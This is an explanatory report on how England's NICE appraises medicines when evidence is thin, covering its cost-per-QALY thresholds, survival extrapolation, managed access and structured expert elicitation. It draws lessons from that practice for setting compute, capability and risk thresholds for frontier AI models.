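# What Health Technology Assessment Can Teach Those Who Set AI Capability Thresholds on Scarce Evidence

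## Health technology assessment and AI thresholds: the background

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured evaluation of a treatment's benefits and costs to advise a health system on whether to pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out this work and makes recommendations for the National Health Service (NHS). The field's international bodies have agreed on a wider definition, given in the HTA Glossary's *health technology assessment* entry. It describes a process that uses "explicit methods" to determine a technology's value at any point in its life, where value can include safety, ethics and effects on carers as well as money.

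AI thresholds are lines past which an AI model is subject to extra duties or stronger safeguards. Governments have set some by the amount of computation used to train a model, and laboratories have set others by what a model can do. Like HTA agencies, the people who apply these thresholds have to act before the evidence they would like exists. This report compares the two fields because NICE makes such decisions dozens of times a year, under written rules and largely in public.

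### What NICE does and who decides

A company with a new medicine sends NICE a review of the clinical evidence and an economic model. An independent academic team, the external assessment group, checks both. A committee then decides whether to recommend the medicine. If it does, regulations require the NHS to fund the medicine, normally within three months. NICE (2022) sets out the procedure in a manual that it last updated in March 2026. By its own count, NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

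The committee is a standing body, independent of the companies and of government. NICE recruits its members by open advertisement for an initial three years. They come from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and regulation, along with lay people who understand patients' perspectives. In one recruitment notice for its *Technology Appraisal Committee*, NICE sought hospital doctors, general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists, health economists and NHS managers. Because the same members judge treatments for many diseases, most will not be specialists in the one under review. Two or three members study the topic closely and present it to the others. Doctors who treat the disease and patients who live with it are invited as experts to give evidence and answer questions, but the committee makes the recommendation.

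### QALYs, ICERs and net health benefit

NICE uses a single unit of health, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), to compare treatments as different as a cancer drug and a treatment for arthritis. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in poorer health. Analysts give each state of health a number called a utility, where full health is 1 and death is 0, and multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state. Patients describe their own health, and the utilities come from the preferences of a sample of the British public.

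Take an invented drug. On current treatment a patient lives three years at a utility of 0.6, which makes 1.8 QALYs. On the new drug the patient lives four years at 0.75, which makes 3.0. The gain is 1.2 QALYs, and the drug costs £30,000 more per patient. (Real models also discount future costs and health by 3.5% a year, which this example leaves out.) The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

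ICER = £30,000 / 1.2 = £25,000 per QALY

NICE compares this figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. It treats this range as a guide to judgement, with no precise cut-off. The invented drug is at the bottom of the range.

Why have a threshold at all? The NHS budget is fixed, so money for one drug comes out of care for somebody else. Net health benefit puts that loss into the sum. YHEC's *Net health benefit* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, gives the formula as the QALYs gained minus the extra cost divided by the threshold:

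At £25,000 per QALY: 1.2 − (30,000 / 25,000) = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0

At £35,000 per QALY: 1.2 − (30,000 / 35,000) ≈ 1.2 − 0.86 = 0.34

Suppose a drug costs the NHS an extra £30,000 per patient and gives each patient 1.2 additional quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the same money would have given other patients 1.2 QALYs, so funding the drug only moves health from one group of people to another. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, other patients lose about 0.86 QALYs, and the population gains about 0.34 QALYs overall for each person treated.

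Comparing an ICER with a threshold is mathematically equivalent to calculating net health benefit, as *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out. The ratio is easier to misread, though. A treatment that saves £30,000 and loses 1.2 QALYs has the same £25,000 ICER as one that costs £30,000 and gains 1.2 QALYs, but at £35,000 per QALY the first has a net health benefit of about −0.34 QALYs. This is one reason NICE wants to see both figures. Both methods depend on the threshold being a fair estimate of what the NHS gives up, and NICE says it lacks the information on competing programmes to set it precisely.

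### Why the health evidence is often thin

NICE aims to publish guidance soon after a treatment reaches the UK, so it often has to decide years before the important facts are known. It prefers evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which patients are assigned at random to the new treatment or the alternative. Even where such a trial exists, it can lack data that the QALY calculation needs.

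One problem is that a cancer trial usually ends while many of its patients are still alive, but the calculation needs average survival over a lifetime. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the deaths recorded during the trial and extend it until everyone in the model has died. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* cites reviews of NICE's cancer appraisals in which every appraisal between 2011 and 2017 involved this kind of extrapolation. On average, analysts extrapolated from 2.9 years of evidence to 25.2 years.

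The choice of curve can matter a great deal. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, explain that each standard curve makes an assumption about the hazard, the risk of death at each moment. One holds it constant, while others let it rise, fall or change direction once. Several curves can fit the trial data about equally well but diverge after the trial ends. When NICE appraised pembrolizumab for advanced oesophageal cancer, the committee found four approaches credible, with estimated gains ranging from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per patient. The cost per QALY was twice as high under the least optimistic approach as under the most optimistic. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, the models' estimates of the share of patients cured differed by 35 percentage points, enough to move the treatment from possibly good value to plainly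 poor value.

Later data could settle such disagreements. But Latimer and Adler write that NICE rarely goes back to check its extrapolations comprehensively, except for drugs in the Cancer Drugs Fund, where a trial can gather more data before NICE makes a final decision.

Evidence on treatments for rare diseases is scarce because there are few patients to study. NICE assessed Strimvelis, a gene therapy for an inherited immune deficiency, on data from 18 people, according to *How are health technology assessment bodies responding to the assessment challenges*. In a group that small, chance can make a treatment look much better or worse than it is, and analysts can hardly tell whether the treatment works better for some patients than for others. Small studies also often take place in a single hospital, and single-centre studies tend to report larger effects than multi-centre studies.

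NICE also wants to know whether a new drug beats what NHS patients would otherwise get, but the company may have tested it against something else. If one trial compared drug A with chemotherapy and another compared drug B with chemotherapy, analysts can use the chemotherapy results to estimate how A compares with B. The estimate is only good if the two trials enrolled similar patients or the analysts can adjust for the differences. In a single-arm trial everyone gets the new drug, so there is no comparison group to link it to other trials in this way.

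In *Trends in NICE technology appraisals of non-small cell lung cancer drugs*, Westerink, Wolters and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 appraisals spanning a decade. One of the team works at the drug company AstraZeneca. Companies made indirect comparisons in 22 of the 30 appraisals, and in five the clinical evidence came from single-arm trials. In one of those five, on crizotinib, the committee even considered data from patients whose tumours had a different mutation. It called this less than ideal and said it should set no precedent.

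*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* covers 47 selected NICE cancer appraisals, of which 35 were based on a large, late-stage (phase 3) randomised trial. Ten relied on earlier-phase studies, eight of which were single-arm. So even when the evidence is called thin, a NICE committee usually starts from an effect measured in patients with the disease and debates how far it can be extrapolated.

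### Thresholds for AI models

Those who set AI thresholds rarely have such a good starting point. Most of their vocabulary appears in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a short paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. "Frontier" means the most advanced general-purpose models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. European and American law both set compute thresholds above which legal duties apply. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know it in advance. It serves as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The proxy is rough because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss a small dangerous model while catching large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute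 only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, leads a developer or regulator to treat the model as needing stronger safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such an ability is more closely related to the harm than a count of operations is, and testers can at least try to measure it. The threshold leaves out context, such as who will have access to the model and what else they would need.

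A risk threshold is a stated probability and size of harm that counts as unacceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example in which an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals will use it for cyberattacks costing the economy a sum X. Risk thresholds directly measure what people care about, but they are the hardest of these thresholds to apply because somebody has to estimate the probability. The Forum also mentions a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold, in which a developer names an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that lead to it, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them.

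A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy linking capability thresholds to required safeguards. Capability thresholds were the most common type of threshold in these frameworks when the Forum wrote in February 2025. A determination is a formal finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold.

The Forum says the risk itself is hard to estimate for frontier AI because there is little historical data, systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and it is difficult to model how a system and the society around it interact. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of a great many flights and understand how aircraft fail.

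The harms themselves add two more obstacles. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a model to people who are trying to build a weapon and record what happens. Successful prevention also produces very little evidence. If a laboratory restricts a model and no attack follows, the restriction may have stopped one or may have been unnecessary. By contrast, after NICE approves a drug, researchers can measure how long the patients who take it live, though they may not always do so.

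Developers measure an AI model's capability and use the result to estimate the probability of harm. Medicine does something similar with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as tumour growth, that stand in for slow ones, such as survival. Researchers can check a surrogate against deaths in past trials. Developers have no comparable set of past cases for a capability that might contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and they rely mostly on expert judgement to get from a test score to a probability of harm.

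### Setting the line, estimating, and deciding

Many arguments about thresholds run together three tasks that are worth keeping apart.

Setting the line means choosing the maximum price for a QALY, or the maximum added risk the public should bear. That choice depends on values as well as facts, and an oncologist's knowledge of a drug gives no special authority over it. The line can also move without new evidence about the drug. When the government raised NICE's range from £20,000–£30,000 to its present level, a drug with an ICER of £25,000 went from the middle of the range to its lower edge.

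Where a case stands relative to the threshold is a question of evidence. Assessors have to estimate a drug's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), or whether an AI model has the capability the threshold describes. Specialist knowledge, better data and better tests all improve these estimates.

When the evidence runs out, the committee has to decide while the estimate is still uncertain. Suppose the plausible survival curves for the invented drug give gains of anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6 QALYs. The ICER could then be anywhere from £37,500, which is above the threshold range, to £18,750, which is below it. A sensible decision depends on the consequences of each possible mistake, so NICE tells its committees to consider how likely a wrong decision is and how it would affect patients and the NHS. An AI laboratory faces a similar choice when tests neither show that a model has a dangerous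 ability nor rule it out.

In AI the first two tasks are easily confused. The statement "A model that can do X needs safeguards" implicitly combines a view about how much risk is acceptable with another about how far X raises the risk. A reader who disagrees with the threshold cannot tell which of the two to dispute. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends an approach that would help: companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, since risk estimates are still unreliable. It also describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. How to determine that a model has crossed a threshold is a separate question, which the Frontier Model Forum listed as open.

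### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Both fields use the word "elicitation", for quite different activities.

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements about an unknown quantity as evidence. It is "structured" when it follows a protocol and the experts give their answers as probability distributions. For the invented drug, an organiser might train several oncologists to recognise common biases, then ask each of them what share of patients will be alive after ten years. One might answer, "probably about 20%, and I would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 35%". NICE allows expert elicitation where trials and other studies are lacking, and prefers the structured form, but warns that even structured results carry a risk of bias and high uncertainty.

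Expert opinion is what experts say, in words or numbers, outside an elicitation exercise. An oncologist who tells the committee that relapses are uncommon after five years is giving an opinion. Such opinions can support or contradict the data, but they usually come without a measure of the expert's uncertainty.

In capability elicitation, testers try to get the best performance they can from an AI model, for instance by improving their instructions, giving it tools or allowing it many attempts. Experts can guess too high or too low, whereas careless testing mostly understates what a model can do. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the testers failed to bring it out. A single determination can require testers to find out what the model can do and experts to then judge how much harm that ability would make possible.

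## How NICE decides when evidence is thin

A NICE appraisal starts with the scope, a document that sets the question before the company submits any evidence. NICE writes a draft naming the patients, the treatments to compare the new drug with, the outcomes that matter and the period over which to count costs and health effects. Patient groups, doctors' organisations, the company and its competitors normally have 28 days to comment, and NICE then publishes a final version. When the company later meets NICE to discuss its approach to the question, NICE will not consider changes to the scope.

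Fixing the question first makes it harder for a company to hide a gap in its evidence. A company whose only trial compared its drug with a placebo would prefer NICE to make the same comparison. But the scope lists the treatments that NHS patients actually get, so a lack of data against them is obvious from the start.

### From submission to final draft

In the most common type of appraisal, which covers a single medicine, the company has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit its evidence. NICE requires a working copy of the economic model with full access to the code. The medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed to address the scope, and the company must let medicines regulators pass such data directly to NICE. If the submission is still inadequate after requests for clarification, NICE can end the appraisal and tell the NHS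 that it cannot make a recommendation.

The external assessment group then reviews the submission. Early on, the group and NICE's own analyst can send the company questions and ask for further analyses, which the company has 14 days to provide. The group writes a critical report on the evidence and the model, and can change the company's assumptions and rerun the model. The company may check the report for factual errors, but the group is responsible for its content.

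The invented drug from the previous section costs an extra £30,000 per patient. The company might assume that the benefit lasts for life, which gives 1.6 QALYs and an ICER of £18,750. The assessment group might assume that the benefit fades once treatment stops, which gives 0.8 QALYs and an ICER of £37,500. The committee then has two figures and knows that they differ because of the assumption about how long the benefit lasts.

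Committee meetings are usually open to the public and the press. Company representatives, clinical experts and patient experts answer questions in the open session. They then leave, and the committee agrees its recommendation in private, normally by consensus. If members vote, the minutes record it.

NICE can go straight to final draft guidance when the committee's recommendation is favourable and in line with the company's submission and expert opinion. It normally consults only when the committee wants to refuse the drug, limit it to research or data collection, restrict it more tightly than the company and experts proposed, or get more information about the price. It then publishes draft guidance that sets out how the committee interpreted the evidence, which assumptions it preferred and the highest ICER it would accept. Stakeholders have 28 days to respond. They can dispute the committee's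 interpretation, but can add new evidence only if the committee asks for it or NICE agrees to accept it.

The committee usually meets again to consider the responses and settle the final draft. Senior NICE staff check that the committee kept to the scope, and the company and other formal participants can then appeal. A later section covers the appeal rules.

The company can also respond by cutting its price. If the new ICER is below the maximum in the draft guidance, the committee's chair can decide that no further meeting is needed. Suppose the maker of the invented drug offers a discount that brings the extra cost down to £20,000. Even the pessimistic estimate of 0.8 QALYs now gives an ICER of £25,000. How long patients will live is as uncertain as before, but that uncertainty no longer affects the decision. A regulator judging whether an AI model is dangerous can't use this approach, because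 there is no price to negotiate.

Most discounts are confidential, and anyone who knew the exact ICER could work them out. NICE therefore allows the ICER to stay secret in many appraisals and says only whether it is above or below an acceptable level. Companies may not hide their study methods, the assessment group's criticisms, or clinical opinions and assumptions, and the QALY gain must be public even when the ICER is secret. Outsiders can usually follow the reasoning about health, but they often cannot check the cost-effectiveness calculation behind the decision.

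### The reference case

The reference case is the standard set of methods that every submission must follow. NICE summarises it in a table, which in plainer words comes to this:

| Choice | Standard method |
|---|---|
| Question and comparators | Those in NICE's scope |
| Whose health counts | Patients and, where relevant, carers |
| Whose costs count | The NHS and publicly funded social care |
| Type of analysis | Cost per QALY, or a comparison of costs alone where the health benefits are similar |
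| Time horizon | Long enough to capture all important differences, often a lifetime |
| Evidence of effect | A systematic review |
| Unit of health | QALYs, with adults' quality of life preferably measured by the EQ-5D questionnaire |
| Who describes quality of life | Patients, carers or both |
| Who values it | A representative sample of the UK population |
| Fairness between patients | Every extra QALY counts equally, except in specified circumstances |
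| Prices | Those that the NHS and social care pay |
| Discounting | 3.5% a year for both costs and health |

The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Several other rows concern questions of value, such as whether a year of life counts for more when the patient is young. NICE answers these questions once, for all drugs, so its committees don't have to argue about them in each appraisal.

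A company can depart from any of these methods, but it must justify the departure, keep the result separate from the reference-case result and estimate how much difference the departure makes. The committee then discusses how much weight to give the alternative.

Discounting shows why the last requirement is useful. Suppose a one-off treatment costs £820,000 and gives a child one extra QALY a year for 50 years. At the standard 3.5% rate, those 50 QALYs are worth about 23.5 today, so the treatment costs about £35,000 per QALY. At 1.5%, they are worth 35, and the cost per QALY falls to about £23,400. With the same clinical evidence, changing the rate moves the treatment from the top of NICE's range to below the bottom.

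NICE lets committees consider a 1.5% discount rate only if the patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and the benefits are likely to last for a very long time. The committee must also be satisfied that the analysis or the commercial deal addresses any costs the NHS could not recover. Without such conditions, every company with a long-lasting treatment would have a reason to ask for the lower rate.

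The reference case mainly helps NICE compare treatments. A committee may judge an arthritis drug one month and a cancer drug the next, and the two ICERs mean roughly the same thing because analysts calculated them in the same way. The reference case also narrows disputes. When the company and the assessment group already agree on the unit of health, the discount rate and the costs to count, they can trace a difference between their results to one or two assumptions about the drug.

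The drawback is that the main result leaves out some real benefits. If a drug lets people go back to work, their wages do not count, although the company may present them separately. NICE considers savings to other public services only if the Department of Health and Social Care agrees, and even then outside the reference case. A company that thinks the EQ-5D misses something important about a disease must normally show this with a synthesis of peer-reviewed studies. Few such studies exist for rare diseases, so NICE will consider other kinds of evidence for them.

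A standard can also fall behind the available methods. A newer version of the EQ-5D offers five possible answers to each question instead of three. NICE supports using it in trials, but companies must convert the answers to the older version's values. This keeps new appraisals consistent with old ones but adds an estimation step.

NICE has written some of the flexibility into its rules. If patients lose at least 85% of their remaining healthy life to a disease, or at least 12 QALYs, the committee may multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2. At 95% or 18 QALYs, the multiplier is 1.7. With a multiplier of 1.2, the invented drug's gain rises from 1.2 to 1.44 QALYs and its ICER falls from £25,000 to about £20,800. NICE wants to see the net health benefit both with and without the multiplier. At £25,000 per QALY, the net health benefit is 0.24 QALYs with the multiplier and zero without it, so the committee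 can see that the benefit comes entirely from the extra value it places on severely ill patients.

NICE deliberately changes its reference case slowly. A separate framework for revising its manuals describes an annual round in which anyone with an interest can suggest a change. An internal panel shortlists suggestions by importance and by whether there is enough evidence to support a new rule. NICE's board must approve major departures from existing practice, unless it delegates the decision. NICE limits how many updates it works on each year, partly to spare companies and committees from constant change. No outsiders sit on the selection panel, so the people who apply the standard also largely control which parts of it are considered for revision.

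### Expert judgement as evidence

A NICE committee can accept expert elicitation for an input when no trial, observational study or patient registry has data on it. It can also accept elicitation when such data exist, if it considers this appropriate in light of all the other evidence.

NICE prefers structured methods for eliciting expert judgement because they are designed to reduce bias and give some indication of how uncertain the experts are, though it warns that they eliminate neither bias nor uncertainty. It wants organisers to follow an existing protocol, such as the Medical Research Council's, which the next section describes.

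Whoever runs the exercise must report its methods from the planning stage onwards, including how they found and chose the experts and how they combined individual answers into a final result, whether by consensus or by calculation. Suppose a company reports only that experts expect 20% of patients to be alive after ten years. Readers can't tell from that figure who the experts were or how much they disagreed. The figure deserves less trust if it came from three doctors who ran the company's own trial than if it came from twelve chosen by a specialist society. It also matters whether the answers ranged from 18% to 22% or from 5% to 40%.

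NICE suggests expert elicitation in a few situations, such as when no data exist to set an input's average or spread. It also suggests it for very rare diseases and novel technologies, where analysts may struggle to say which values are plausible. Experts may also help to design the model, in which case the company must say how many took part, what they did and how it chose them. NICE's own rules set no minimum number of experts and do not require anyone to test them on questions with known answers. Much of the quality control therefore depends on the protocol the organisers choose and how closely the assessment group examines the result.

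NICE has rules about the independence of experts who attend committee meetings. Usually no more than two clinical experts attend, and they must be in active practice and work mainly in the NHS. They cannot hold a post with the company or a relevant competitor, unless their absence would seriously compromise the committee's work. They may have advised the company if they declare it. They leave before the committee decides, so they can inform the estimate but cannot vote on whether the NHS should pay.

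### Putting a number on the doubt

A single ICER can hide a lot of uncertainty. NICE therefore asks for the probability that the committee would decide differently if it knew the drug's true cost-effectiveness. To estimate this, analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the costs and QALYs, and repeats this many times. The analysts then count how often the drug is good value at £25,000 and at £35,000 per QALY.

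Assume that the invented drug's extra cost is exactly £30,000 and that every gain between 0.8 and 1.6 QALYs is equally likely. The drug costs less than £25,000 per QALY if the gain is more than 1.2, which has a probability of 50%. It costs more than £35,000 per QALY if the gain is less than about 0.86, which has a probability of (0.86 − 0.8) / 0.8, or roughly 7%. A committee willing to pay £35,000 per QALY would have little reason to worry about these odds, but if its limit were £25,000, the drug would be as likely to miss the limit as to meet it.

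The 0.86 figure is a switching value, the point at which an input would change the decision. It can make the committee's job easier, because members who cannot say whether the true gain is 1.1 or 1.3 QALYs may still agree that a gain below 0.86 is unlikely.

These probabilities only cover the uncertainties analysts have built into the model. If the survival curve has the wrong shape, all 10,000 runs of the model will repeat that mistake, so NICE also wants separate results for different plausible model structures. Where the model runs beyond the trial data, one scenario should assume that the drug gives no further benefit once patients stop taking it. The company must also point out uncertainties that more evidence or expert advice is unlikely to reduce.

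### Deciding within a range

NICE's cost-effectiveness range works mainly by changing what the committee has to explain. Below £25,000 per QALY, NICE expects the cost-effectiveness estimate normally to carry the decision, and a committee that still says no must explain its doubts about the model's inputs or the certainty of the result. Between £25,000 and £35,000 the committee must refer explicitly to how certain the ICER is, to any benefits the QALY leaves out and to effects on health inequalities. Above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case on the same grounds. (For a small programme of highly specialised treatments, the equivalent figure is £100,000.)

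An uncertain estimate can therefore count against a drug at any price, but the committee has to give a fuller explanation if it rejects a cheap one.

Committees also want more certainty when more of the NHS budget is at stake. Suppose the invented drug really gains only 0.8 QALYs per patient, and the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for £25,000. Treating one patient then deprives other patients of 1.2 QALYs, a net loss of 0.4. Approving the drug would lose 40 QALYs if 100 patients took it and 20,000 if 50,000 did. The evidence about the drug may be equally weak in both cases, but NICE tells committees that they may need stronger evidence in the second.

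Wrongly refusing a drug does harm too. If the true gain is 1.6 QALYs, the population loses a net 0.4 QALYs for every patient who goes without the drug. When committees weigh the likelihood and consequences of a mistake, NICE wants them to refer explicitly to the risks and benefits for patients and to whether anything can reduce the risks. It gives no formula for combining these considerations, so two committees could follow the instruction faithfully and reach different answers.

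Committees are normally more cautious when the evidence is less certain. NICE makes an exception for rare diseases, treatments mainly for children, and innovative and complex technologies, because good evidence is particularly hard to produce in these cases. A committee may then accept more uncertainty, but it must first consider how the disease or treatment hinders research. It should also be careful about accepting more uncertainty if the company has not provided the best evidence that could reasonably be expected.

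This last condition separates evidence nobody could have collected from evidence the company chose not to collect. If a disease affects 40 people in England, a trial of 18 may be the best anyone can do. A trial of 18 people with a common disease leaves just as much statistical uncertainty, but the company could have run a bigger one, and without the condition it could benefit from not doing so.

In *Still elegantly muddling through?*, Calnan, Hashem and Brown examined how closely committees follow rules like these. They studied three of NICE's four committees as they appraised three drugs between 2012 and 2014, observing nine of the ten meetings, including the closed sessions, and interviewing 41 people. The committees refused two of the drugs and gave the third a conditional yes.

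In one meeting, members had to extrapolate from 16 weeks of data to 32 months, which one of them said "fills me with horror". Another said in the closed session that the committee could "get away with a lot of uncertainty" while the price was far from the threshold, but that this would get harder as the price approached it. This is sensible, because an ICER estimate of £10,000 can be badly wrong without changing the decision, while at £29,000 a small error can change it.

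But committee members struggled with the volume of the documents and the complexity of the models, and one chair admitted to having no sense of whether a model was correct. One member described being "softer at the edges" about childhood illness, but didn't know whether the rest of the committee felt the same. Today's manual makes that leniency an explicit rule and requires the committee to consider the reason for it.

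Calnan and colleagues saw what happened in private, which NICE's published guidance does not show. They found that people in the process combined the formal procedure with informal tactics, some collective and some individual, to deal with the uncertainty. Even when written rules require a committee to give reasons, a complex model is still hard to judge for members who usually receive the papers one to two weeks before the first meeting. The study covered only three appraisals, too few to show what is typical, and NICE has since changed both its manual and its threshold.

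### More answers than yes and no

A committee that had to choose between approval and refusal would often make a costly mistake when evidence was thin. NICE gives its committees several intermediate options:

| Recommendation | When the committee uses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Can be used | The evidence supports the drug | The NHS must fund it, normally within three months |
| Can be used in specific circumstances | The evidence supports it only for some patients or settings | The NHS must fund it for those patients |
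| Managed access (medicines only) | The drug could plausibly be good value, and new data could settle the main doubts | A dedicated fund, for a limited time |
| More research needed | Evidence of benefit is absent, weak or uncertain, but the potential is significant | No NHS funding requirement |
| Should not be used | The evidence does not support it, and more evidence is unlikely to help | No NHS funding requirement |

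NICE has a separate form of temporary approval for devices, diagnostic tests and digital products. It lets hospitals use them while evidence is collected but does not oblige the NHS to pay for them.

The choice between these options affects what can be learned later. If every patient can get a drug from their own hospital, few have a reason to join a trial in which they might be given something else. So before a committee recommends more research, it must consider how its recommendation would affect the chances of doing that research. It must also weigh the interests of current patients against those of future patients, who would benefit from a better-informed decision.

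### Managed access and the Cancer Drugs Fund

Managed access is NICE's time-limited recommendation of a medicine while evidence on named uncertainties is collected. The money comes from two dedicated funds, the Cancer Drugs Fund and the Innovative Medicines Fund. The committee must first decide that it cannot recommend the drug in the ordinary way. It can then consider managed access if NICE's three conditions hold:

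1. The drug has a plausible potential to be cost-effective at the price currently agreed, but the evidence is too uncertain.
2. New evidence that could sufficiently support a recommendation is expected from trials, or could come from patients who take the drug in the NHS.
3. It is feasible to collect the data within a reasonable time, at most five years, without undue burden.

The first condition excludes drugs that would be poor value even on optimistic assumptions. The second and third exclude drugs whose main uncertainties would still be unresolved in five years.

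The company must propose a price and a plan for collecting data. NICE then assesses whether the plan would work. It considers, for example, whether the data are reasonably likely to settle the question, whether collection can begin as soon as patients get the drug, and how much extra work the plan would create for hospitals. The committee and stakeholders receive this assessment 28 days before the meeting.

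If the committee agrees, the parties write a data collection agreement, which NICE publishes with the final draft guidance. The agreement lists the uncertainties, the eligible patients, the outcomes to measure, the data sources, the length of data collection and the analyses the company must produce. For the invented drug, the main uncertainty might be survival after the fifth year, and the source might be longer follow-up of the patients in the original trial. A group monitors progress, and its members include NICE, NHS England, the company and the organisations that hold the data. Agreements of more than two years may also have a midpoint review, which can recommend continuing, deciding early or, in exceptional circumstances, withdrawing the guidance.

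At the end of the managed access period, NICE appraises the drug again. Managed access is no longer an option, so the committee must either recommend the drug or refuse it. NICE can also withdraw the guidance without a full appraisal if the company has broken its commitments in a way that can't be put right, fails to make a complete submission or does not pay the fee, or if the new data have already undermined the original case. After a withdrawal, the company must hand over the clinical evidence and meet patient groups and doctors' organisations to explain what happened.

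While a drug is in managed access, NICE does not count it as established NHS practice, so later appraisals cannot use it as a comparator. Otherwise a company could make its drug look good by comparing it with another expensive drug not yet shown to be worth its price.

The most direct objection to the scheme is that the NHS pays for drugs that may turn out to be poor value, and it cannot get back the care that the money would have bought for others. NICE's answer is the temporary price, which is meant to compensate for the uncertainty. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it does so, because the commercial agreements are confidential.

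The new data may also fail to settle the question. Cancer models have typically extrapolated from about three years of evidence to 25, so even five more years of follow-up would leave about 17 years without data. The extra follow-up is still useful, because survival curves that differ at year 25 often begin to separate much earlier, and a few more years can rule some of them out. If everyone in the scheme takes the drug, the committee also needs evidence of how they would have fared without it, either from a continuing trial with a comparison group or from good records of similar patients on other treatments. NICE's feasibility check should identify plans that have neither.

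Another worry is that withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing it in the first place. By the end of the period, doctors are used to prescribing it, and patients know people it seems to have helped. NICE has tried to limit this pressure by fixing the end date in advance and ruling out a second term. If the committee says no, people who have not yet had the drug can no longer get it on the NHS. These rules make refusal automatic if the company stops cooperating, but if it submits new evidence and the result is still borderline, the committee has to resist the pressure itself.

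Finally, managed access could reward companies for submitting weak evidence. A company has less reason to pay for a longer trial before launch if the NHS will buy the drug while the data come in. The lower temporary price and the risk of losing the market after a few years reduce this incentive. So does the requirement that the company publicly name the gaps in its evidence and commit to a date by which it will try to fill them.

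## How expert judgements are turned into probabilities: the Medical Research Council protocol

Companies often rely on expert judgement without explaining how they obtained it. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE between October 2018 and April 2019. In 23 of them, experts had supplied figures for the company's model, 173 in all. Only four of the 23 gave details of the method, such as the questionnaire, so readers of the other 19 would have struggled to judge how carefully the figures had been obtained.

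The protocol NICE gives as an example comes from a project partly funded by the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public research funder. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps and the reasons for them.

### Asking about things experts have seen

The organisers first work out which inputs could change the decision, because every extra question takes up the experts' time. They then turn each input into a question about an observable quantity, meaning one that an analyst could calculate simply if the data existed. The share of patients alive after five years is one example. A hazard or an odds ratio is much harder to picture, even for a doctor who treats the disease every week, but analysts can work out the hazard afterwards from the survival figures.

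Some quantities constrain each other. Suppose an oncologist gives one distribution for the share of patients alive at five years and a separate one for the share alive at ten. A computer drawing a value from each will sometimes have more people alive at ten years than at five, which is impossible. To avoid this, the organisers can ask how many of 100 patients will be alive at five years, and then what share of those survivors will live another five. If the answers are 40 and one half, ten-year survival is 20%. Whatever the answers, ten-year survival can't exceed five-year survival.

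Bojke and colleagues also think doctors will find median survival easier to judge than the mean. Patients move away or change hospitals, so a doctor may know roughly when half of their patients had died but not how long the last survivors lived.

An example from asthma shows how much the wording of a question matters. Researchers in Sheffield had built a cost-effectiveness model of breath tests for asthma, and its results depended heavily on how long a wrong diagnosis goes uncorrected. They asked six experts for the average time, with a 95% confidence interval. Four replied, and only one gave numbers. The other replies included "unknowable" and "impossible to answer".

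Bojke and colleagues tried again with four general practitioners. They described patients with mild, moderate and severe symptoms, and asked what share of each group would come back to the health service within a set time. With this better wording, all four could give ranges, although one said that misdiagnosis was too rare for him to think about in this way. But the ranges still differed widely. For adults with severe symptoms who had been wrongly diagnosed with asthma, the ranges for return within a year were 5–25%, 30–70%, 75–100% and 90–100%.

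A virologist who has to give the probability that an AI model will contribute to a pandemic is in a similar position to the first group of asthma experts. The virologist could probably say more about how many of 100 graduate students would complete a particular laboratory procedure with the model's help, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk of a pandemic from that number.

### Choosing and training the experts

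The protocol gives knowledge of the subject priority over skill with probabilities, which few doctors have had much practice using. A training session is long enough for the organisers to teach the basics of probability, but not a subject like oncology.

Organisers should recruit at least five experts. One study that Bojke and colleagues cite found that groups of three to sixteen performed best, with about six being ideal. More are needed if the experts all know the same things, because a sixth person who has read the same papers and trained at the same hospital adds little. Organisers should therefore look for varied backgrounds and views, and be careful about recruiting through personal recommendations, which tend to produce a group of similar people.

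Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. The doctors who know most about a new drug may well have run its trials, so excluding everyone with a stake could remove most of the expertise. The protocol instead tells organisers to minimise conflicts, record those that remain and include people who had no part in designing the exercise. A range of viewpoints can at least reduce the effect of the remaining conflicts.

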